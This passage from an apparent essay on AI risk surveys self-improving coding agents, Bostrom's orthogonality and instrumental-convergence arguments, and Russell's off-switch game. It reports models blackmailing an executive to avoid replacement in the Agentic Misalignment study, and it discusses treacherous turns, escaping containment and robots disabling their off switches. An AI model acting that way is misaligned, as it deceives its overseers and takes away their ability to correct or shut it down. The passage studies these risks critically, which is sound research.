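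This is direct evidence on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, though on a very small scale. Ability at a task was correlated with ability to design a better successor, but only weakly.

With the new measure, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks using 517 hours of processor time, while the Darwin version solved 53.3% using 1,231 hours. The scores differ by only two tasks, so the reduction in processor time is the more convincing result. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, performance rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because SWE-bench problems may have been in some models' training data, Wang and colleagues also tried a newer benchmark, where their agent solved 27.0% of tasks and the previous leader solved 24.7%.

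Wang and colleagues also proved that knowing exactly how good an agent's descendants would become is enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that testers can repeat every trial under the same conditions, and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber designed the original machine for the opposite situation. It has only one life, so it cannot start again after trying out a way of living, and working on proofs takes time it could have spent earning reward.

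Replacing proof with testing made the idea workable, but it removed the protection for the machine's goal. A Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite serves its utility function. An agent in the Darwin version only needs to do well on a test chosen by people, and anything the test does not measure can change from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could amplify unwanted behaviour, and they ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) also cautions that higher benchmark scores do not show that an agent is safe or that it has improved at anything outside the benchmark.

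By 2026 companies were raising large sums for this kind of work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traced it to his own diploma thesis. In September he became chief scientific advisor to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers had helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says he will take part in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement.

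Schmidhuber now considers self-improving software practical, but thinks that full self-improvement also requires hardware that improves itself. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) reports that Schmidhuber expects robots to learn to operate the machines and tools that only people can operate today. They could then build more robots, and eventually a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. Such a civilization could not rely on testing the way coding agents do, because researchers can delete a bad agent and restart the experiment, but nobody can do that with a bad generation of robots that has already built its own factories.

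## Bostrom on goals, power and the loss of control

Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be as hard to undo as Schmidhuber's self-building robots. If it had the wrong goals, it would stop people from replacing it or changing those goals, so humanity would probably get only one chance to set them correctly. His account of how this could happen became the best-known argument for worrying about advanced AI.

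Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dealt with the goals an intelligent machine might have. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, added how such a machine might gain power and how people might try to control it. Neither work lays the argument out as a numbered list, though some critics have, among them *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. In outline, it has four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and may well do so this century.
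2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that gives no weight to human life.
3. Almost any final goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and to stop others from interfering.
4. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take over the world.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, unless people make a special effort to prevent it. He warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but he thought the usual view, that people could safely ignore the subject for now, was substantially worse.

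He supported the first premise by describing several routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation, genetic selection and better-organised networks of people. *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a post on a machine-learning blog, objected that machines may never surpass humans in everything. People can think much faster than they can communicate, and if emotional intelligence results from this bottleneck, a computer without the bottleneck might be unable to emulate it. This objection doesn't affect the argument, which requires only a machine that is much better than humans at planning, persuasion and engineering.

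### Orthogonality and the Kantian alternative

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes doesn't restrict its position on the other. He allowed some exceptions, such as that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

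The designs in the two previous sections give the thesis some support. AIXI and the Gödel machine both leave the goal unspecified, and the rest of each design works the same way whatever goal someone chooses. Bostrom's examples were machines whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thought such goals would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values.

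Chalmers had leaned towards Hume's similar view but left open Immanuel Kant's alternative. Kant held that morality is a demand of reason itself, because a rational agent acts only on principles that it could want everyone to follow. Making a promise one intends to break fails this test, since promises would be worthless if everybody did it. If Kant was right, a fully rational machine would see that destroying humanity is wrong and so would not do it.

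Bostrom replied that his thesis was about intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to move all his suffering to Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine could lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

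This reply works partly by definition. A Kantian can answer that a machine able to outwit governments must be good at questioning its own assumptions, and that it would be odd if it questioned everything except its goals. Nobody has shown that such a machine is impossible, or how likely it is. Clever, ruthless people are some evidence that good planning does not require good morals, although a Kantian would say that they are not fully rational. The Kantian view is also a fragile reason for confidence, because it would have to hold for every powerful machine that anyone builds.

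### Instrumental convergence

The danger comes from the third premise, since with orthogonality alone a sand-counter might simply count sand. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-pursuing systems will develop "drives" useful for almost any goal. Burden and colleagues list self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, resistance to changes in the goal, and the acquisition of resources.

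Bostrom called the same idea instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, he noted, but nobody has a drive to do so. His own list was slightly different:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose goal changes will stop working for the present one.
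- Cognitive enhancement: better thinking leads to better plans.
- Technological perfection: better tools get more out of the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

All of these have exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not protect every copy, as long as one carries on with the same goal. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might also do less of its own thinking if it can rely on good advice. Bostrom illustrated this with the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain.

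Bostrom thought the reasons to acquire resources were strongest for a superintelligence without rivals. By launching a single spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds, it could gradually settle much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for defences, backup systems and computers to plan with.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments of this kind. Bostrom defines instrumental convergence by saying that certain things would increase an agent's chances of success, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. But something can be useful and still not be worth the drawbacks of getting it. More money would help with most people's plans, but few people rob banks to get it. Bostrom would answer that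 deterrents such as prison weaken as an agent becomes more powerful, so the third premise depends heavily on the fourth.

### A million paperclips

Bostrom's most famous example shows how the premises work together. In an early version, which Ough quotes, a machine given the task of improving a paperclip factory improves itself and then begins "transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into places that make paperclips. The machine would threaten people even without hostility towards them, because their bodies contain usable atoms, they depend on resources it could use, and they might try to switch it off.

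Bostrom argued that a machine would keep making paperclips even if its goal were only to make at least one million. Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine and failure 0, and that after making a million paperclips it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. Stopping then has an expected value of 0.999999. If it makes some spares, in case it miscounted or a few are defective, it might become 99.99999% sure, which raises the expected value to 0.9999999. The gain is tiny, but the machine carries on because it can never be completely certain and nothing in the goal counts against making more.

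If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, the machine will not make spares, but it can count the paperclips again, inspect each one, and build more computers to check whether its memory and sensors are reliable. Asking for anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails because the machine can still keep checking. Bostrom also considered a machine that accepts the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It might build one modest factory, but it might also cause disaster, because the plan that makes success as probable as possible also meets the 95% standard and could be the first one the machine finds.

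As Bostrom acknowledged, these examples all assume that extra effort does not count against the machine's goal. If each further round of checking counted as a loss of 0.0001, it would outweigh a gain of 0.0000009, and the machine would stop. He mentioned penalties for plans with very wide effects as one possible solution, but the designer then has to define a penalty that covers everything people would mind losing, which is nearly as hard as writing down human values. The examples are therefore good evidence that simple goals are more dangerous than they look, but much weaker evidence that nobody can find a safe one.

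Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal in a way that the people who set it never intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses an objection it attributes to most lay people: how can a machine be intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet so unsophisticated that it takes smiley faces for happiness? Bostrom answered that the machine may understand what its programmers meant. But its goal is what they wrote, so their intentions would matter to it only as useful information, for example to help it pretend to share them.

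### The growth model

The fourth premise depends partly on how quickly machines improve. Bostrom expressed this as a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimization power, the well-directed effort put into improving the system by its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling O doubles the rate, and doubling R halves it.

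Suppose first that the system does all the work itself, so that O = I, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the system's starting intelligence. If k is one year, intelligence doubles about every 8.3 months for as long as these conditions last.

Suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so dI/dt = I². If intelligence starts at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 it becomes infinite, which is a singularity in Hutter's strict sense. Like Hutter, Bostrom expected the laws of physics to stop the growth before then.

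Bostrom's own example is a little more realistic, because outsiders keep helping. At first their steady effort doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months. At what he called the crossover, the system contributes as much as they do, and after that it contributes more. If recalcitrance keeps falling as before, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

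Benthall (2017) pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance might rise instead, as the easy discoveries run out. If it rises in step with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows linearly, by about the same amount every year. In the table, all three cases start from the same crossover, and outsiders continue to help.

| Intelligence compared with the crossover | Recalcitrance falls (Bostrom's example) | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence |
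|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 4.5 years |
| 8 times | 15 months | 39 months | 12 years |
| 1,000 times | 18 months | 13 years | about 2,100 years |

The equation's result depends almost entirely on R, the recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure. Bostrom did consider that recalcitrance might rise, although Benthall wrote that Bostrom does not mention the possibility. Bostrom thought that growth could still be fast if the rise was slight, and he expected recalcitrance to fall greatly around the human level, because a new machine could quickly run on more hardware, for example, or read the whole internet.

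Members of an online reading group found this part of the book weak in their discussion *Superintelligence 6*. One of them asked why a fast-reading machine would not have read most of the internet already, while still less intelligent than a human. This was a good prediction, because language models do that reading early in their development. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, a doubled pace for ten times the labour, also points towards rising recalcitrance. On that estimate, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense rose about fivefold, unless labour is a poor measure of optimization power.

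Benthall went further and argued that a machine cannot improve much only by rewriting itself. Intelligence requires good predictions, which depend on accurate calculation, speed, sensible starting assumptions and data. Accuracy has an upper limit, hardware limits speed, and a machine can't find out which assumptions are right without observing the world. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion in an isolated machine, but less serious if the machine can buy computers and run experiments. Benthall admitted that the argument was not decisive.

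### Decisive strategic advantage

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom thought a project with this advantage might use it to create a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

To see how large a lead one project might have over the next, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union had competed. The gap between them was 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 months for the fusion bomb and one month for putting a person into space. One project will almost certainly finish the rise from human level to superintelligence before the next begins if it takes hours or days, but several will probably go through it together if it takes decades.

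In between, small leads can become decisive. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader becomes superintelligent after twelve months, when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. He compared them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first passes the top and speeds down the other side.

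How much the lead matters also depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance falls, as in the table's first case, a rival six months behind would have less than four times its starting intelligence when the leader reached 1,000 times. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the rival would have reached almost 800 times, and the two would be close competitors. Anyone who doubts that recalcitrance falls therefore has reason to doubt the fourth premise as well.

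Bostrom recognised that followers can copy a leader's ideas, and that governments can tax a leader or break it up. But he thought an AI might keep its secrets better than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

### Testing and control

Bostrom argued that good behaviour in an isolated environment would be very little evidence that a new AI was safe to release. A friendly machine would behave well, but so would an unfriendly one that was intelligent enough to realise that people would otherwise keep it locked up. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the unfriendly machine becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

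Bostrom warned that experience could make people overconfident. He imagined years in which self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People learn that more intelligent AI is safer, which is true until a machine can plan around its overseers. A machine could become dangerous without ever planning to deceive anyone. If its goal is to please its sponsor, it might do good work for years, then discover that it could please the sponsor much more by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

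Bostrom divided possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. One form of capability control is a physical box. It would need a metal mesh, because even a computer without robot arms might send radio signals by shuffling electrons around its circuits. Bostrom regarded such measures as helpful extras. A box makes a superintelligence less useful, and like Vinge and Chalmers, he doubted that it would hold one for long.

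Designing a machine that responds safely to its own off switch is also surprisingly hard. Burden and colleagues describe work by the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine that assigns a value to being shut down. If the value is too low, the machine resists being shut down. If it is too high, the machine tries to get people to shut it down. If the machine is exactly indifferent to being shut down, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

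### Whether the premises describe real machines

Goertzel, who had proposed an "AI Nanny" in the debate over Chalmers's paper, wrote one of the longest replies, a review essay with the same title as the book, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He accepted that superintelligence is possible and that it might follow human-level AI within years, but he rejected the inference that what could happen probably would. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics in principle allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about this.

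Bostrom could reply that he only needed the orthogonality thesis to rebut the idea that a superintelligence is bound to be wise and kind. He had said that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that any particular goal is easy to build. But the fear of catastrophe is justified only if bad goals are also reasonably likely, and his main support for that was that simple goals are easier to program than human ones.

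Goertzel answered that people will build the first artificial minds, teach them and work with them, rather than pick them at random from all possible minds. His description of how AI would be made has held up well. Developers train a language model on human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people value, and then train it further to behave as they wish. They do not program a single simple goal into it. A machine that cares only about paperclips therefore seems less likely than it did in 2014. But a model can know what people value without sharing those values, so this training does not guarantee that it wants what its developers want.

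Goertzel also doubted that powerful machines would protect their goals. A system free to design any successor has more options than one whose successor must share its goals, so the first should win a competition between the two. This is a good objection to goal-content integrity as a universal rule. But it isn't very reassuring for humans, because a competition that rewards only power would produce the kind of machines Hutter and Schmidhuber expected, and those machines would have no special reason to look after people.

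His deepest disagreement was about what intelligence is. Following the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, he described it as "open-ended", a process of growth in which a mind keeps revising its goals as it learns. Children, for example, become interested in new things as they grow, rather than just getting better at what they wanted as babies. Burden and colleagues make a related point, that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximize anything.

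The paperclip example does not describe real machines if they have no fixed final goals. But a weaker form of the third premise can still hold, because even an agent that pursues a goal only for a while, over several steps, has a reason to remove whatever stands in its way. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this on 16 language models working as email assistants in fictional companies. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

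The experimenters had designed the situation so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid replacement, and the models' training data included many stories in which characters do similar things. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave like this in ordinary work. It does show that a system with no simple, permanent goal can still act to avoid being replaced.

In "Don't Worry about Superintelligence" (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence friendly, but he classed this among the unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve. He argued that a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. People are usually optimistic about such problems because researchers learn from their failures. Bostrom's central claim was that the first serious failure might also be the last, so Agar's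 argument works only if people can learn enough from weaker systems.

More recently, Agar and Vilaça argued in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that the subject gets too much attention because it makes a good story. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. They write that people can worry about only so much, and that fear of such a machine may leave too little concern for climate change. This may be true of the public, but it is about how people divide their attention, not whether Bostrom's premises are true.

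### How people received the book

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed.

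Goertzel noticed the change in his own conversations. People used to tell him that building human-level AI was crazy. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it, and then whether the physicist Stephen Hawking was worried that it would kill everybody. Peter Norvig of Google told him that people had quite suddenly gone from outrage at the supposed failure of AI research to outrage at its possible success.

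Goertzel thought nearly all of the book's main ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing, and that Bostrom's contribution was to present them with an analytic philosopher's care, as Chalmers had done for the singularity. He also found the book one-sided. Its eighth chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but the book has no equivalent chapter on utopia. The book's politics troubled him more. Bostrom had written that an international project to build a safe superintelligence might have to physically isolate its scientists from the rest of the world. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called this "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few.

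### From preventing disaster to the cost of delay

Bostrom's later work gives much more space to what people could gain. *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that superintelligence goes well and asks what people would do once machines can do everything better. The problem would extend beyond the loss of paid work, because many hobbies and family duties would also lose their practical point if a pill could replace exercise and a robot were a better parent. Bostrom does not think this would make life worthless, since people could still have pleasure, beautiful experiences and activities they choose for their own sake.

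In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence and compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years,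 the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure depends on a cure for ageing.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose this research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. On the same assumptions about death rates, life expectancy is longest with a delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, people lose more from another year of ordinary deaths than they gain in safety. In Bostrom's own tables, most of the recommended delays are shorter than ten years, though they are longer if people discount the distant future. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

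The surgical comparison leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would rather live out their 40 years. The calculation also gives no weight to people who might live later, none of whom would be born if humanity went extinct. Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting those lives can justify even a very long delay if it makes extinction less likely.

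Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summed up the paper's message as "so we should go for it" in his newsletter *Import AI 445*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

The change is mainly one of emphasis. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, had already weighed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, and a section of his 2014 book is headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". But that book was mostly concerned with humanity's long-term future, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out. In a note to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse timing from the long-term perspective as well, but put it off for later work that "might never get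 done".

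## Russell on machines that pursue the wrong objective

Stuart Russell was harder for AI researchers to dismiss than Bostrom, a philosopher who had never built an AI system. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which many researchers first learned the subject. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a 2013 blog post from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, reports that 1,200 universities used the book and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science.

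Russell thought that AI researchers had defined success wrongly from the start, and that the mistake would do more harm as machines improved. His argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion, or on machines being conscious or hostile.

### From the textbook to *Human Compatible*

Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that his central question came from David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist causes consternation by asking a panel of famous theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell realized that someone could similarly ask the leaders of AI, "What if you succeed?" The first edition of his AI textbook, published in 1995, ended with a section on this question, which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

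The third edition, in 2010, said much more, giving a paragraph or two each to five risks, such as unemployment, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. Russell and Norvig described three ways this could happen. A machine might misjudge the situation, like a missile defence system that detects an attack when there is none. People might give the machine the wrong utility function. The machine's learning might also change it in ways nobody intended. They illustrated the second with a machine built to minimise human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best plan would be to kill everyone as soon as possible.

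In 2010 Russell and Norvig considered unintended learning the most serious of these dangers, but Russell later based his case on the danger of giving a machine the wrong utility function. They also cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and MIRI was pleased to see such work get "mainstream academic exposure". Their textbook therefore introduced computer science students to ideas from outside the universities several years before Bostrom's book appeared.

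By 2013 Russell was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He organised a panel on the effects of AI at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and in November he tried out his views on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including human extinction, eternal life and a visit from aliens. He chose superintelligent AI, partly because it might prevent extinction and make eternal life possible. He committed himself to this position publicly in April 2014, in a newspaper article written with Tegmark and two others.

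Later that year he set out the argument in a comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine" on Edge, a website where scientists and other writers debate. He expanded it into a book, *Human Compatible*.

### What the objective leaves out

From the beginning, AI researchers have called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Russell calls this approach the "standard model" and points out that researchers in control theory, economics and statistics use it too. He explains its weakness by citing a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

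People can rarely be sure that a machine's objective includes everything they care about, because they care about far more things than they can list. Russell's 2014 comment explains what happens to the things left out, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted. Suppose a system controls n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of these may be something people care about. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

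A simple example shows why greater capability makes this problem worse. A machine runs a factory solely to maximise the value of the goods. The owners also care about a river, which they forgot to mention. Taking x units of water from the river adds x units of value but does x²/100 units of damage to the river.

| Water the machine can take | Value of the goods | Damage to the river | Net value to the owners |
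|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | −200 |

The machine improves by its own measure in every row. The owners also benefit at first, so early experience would give them no reason to stop, much as Bostrom feared with his self-driving vehicles. In "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out general conditions under which this happens. If the things people value compete for limited resources and the objective omits some of them, continued optimisation can eventually make people worse off without limit. Omitting something does little harm if it does not compete with the objective, but this is true of few objectives when a machine can use almost any kind of matter or energy.

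In 2014, Russell dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" as a concern and focused instead on the ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that do well by the stated objective. He later wrote in an essay for Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions."

Even a fairly simple program could do harm in this way. Russell's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to get users to click, and he argued that it does this partly by making their political views more extreme, because people with more extreme views click more predictably. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

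Russell's example fits his theory, but he stated as fact an effect that researchers have had trouble finding. "How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?" (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the sites, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment could not detect effects that take years or that spread through a whole society, so Russell may still be right.

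Russell's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so most of the objections to Chalmers do not apply to it. Someone who expects diminishing returns and slow improvement in machines still has to explain how to give them the right objectives. But without a very capable machine, the argument implies accidents rather than extinction, since people can usually turn off a system that is harming them. Russell relied on instrumental convergence to argue that accidents could become a permanent loss of control. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

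### Rutherford and Szilard

Many of Russell's colleagues thought the subject could wait because superhuman AI was centuries away. Russell answered with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. In Russell's words, the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours".

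"Essentially solved" is an exaggeration. Szilard needed an element that gives off more than one neutron for each one it absorbs, but he did not know of one. Other scientists discovered nuclear fission in uranium at the end of 1938, and Szilard confirmed in March 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942, about nine years after the walk. Russell's 2014 comment began with the 1939 experiment, so he knew the idea was only the first step.

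Russell also picked only one case. Experts have often been right to call something impossible, and the AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, as Simon was about chess. The story therefore tells us little about when human-level AI will arrive. It does show that a leading expert's confident denial is weak evidence when the obstacle is a missing idea, because nobody can predict when the idea will come. That was enough for Russell's argument in 2014, when he wrote that the case for preparing required only a convincing argument that the danger was more than infinitesimal, rather than a proof.

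The game of Go is a better example, from AI itself. Some experts had predicted that no program would beat the best human players until 2097, if ever, but one did so in 2016 and again in 2017.

Russell found some of the later denials odd. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he quotes a report from Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study that found "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. *Human Compatible* compares such reassurance to that of a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

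### Learning what people want

Russell did not want to stop AI research. In 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for the regulation of basic research, which he thought "both infeasible and misdirected". He wanted researchers to change the goal of the field, so that machines would pursue people's objectives instead of their own. In slides from January 2017, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he reduced the proposal to three principles:

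1. A robot should have no aim except to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what people value.
3. Its best evidence about this is how people behave.

Russell had worked on part of this problem since the late 1990s through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what the person is trying to achieve. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee but, as Russell explained on Edge, should not start wanting coffee for itself.

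"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley, describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Both players gain if the robot learns quickly, so the human has a reason to teach it, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching.

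They illustrated this with paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 51 cents to the human and a staple 49 cents, but the robot does not know this. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the human makes only what she prefers, she produces two paperclips. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Her own two items are then worth two cents less, but the total is $4.08 higher. One of each is her best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents.

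The same framework should make a machine careful about things nobody has mentioned. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that such a machine will generally avoid changing parts of the world whose value it does not know. In the factory, it would leave the river alone or ask about it, whereas the standard model treats anything missing from the objective as worthless.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, examined whether such a machine would let people turn it off. In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

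Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who knows the true value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot therefore defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about what it is trying to maximise, and the robot gives up nothing to get it.

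The result depends on how the robot interprets the switch. If the switch had an even chance of turning the robot off, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to turn itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of random shutdown to lightning. Earlier designs, such as Soares's, could at best make a machine indifferent to its off switch, whereas this design gives the robot a reason to keep it.

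Humans make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e. This is better than 0 as long as e is below about 43%. But the robot's tolerance for human error falls quickly as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile |
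|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Beyond these error rates, the robot in the first row switches itself off, which is harmless. In the other three rows, it disables the switch and acts. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to act alone.

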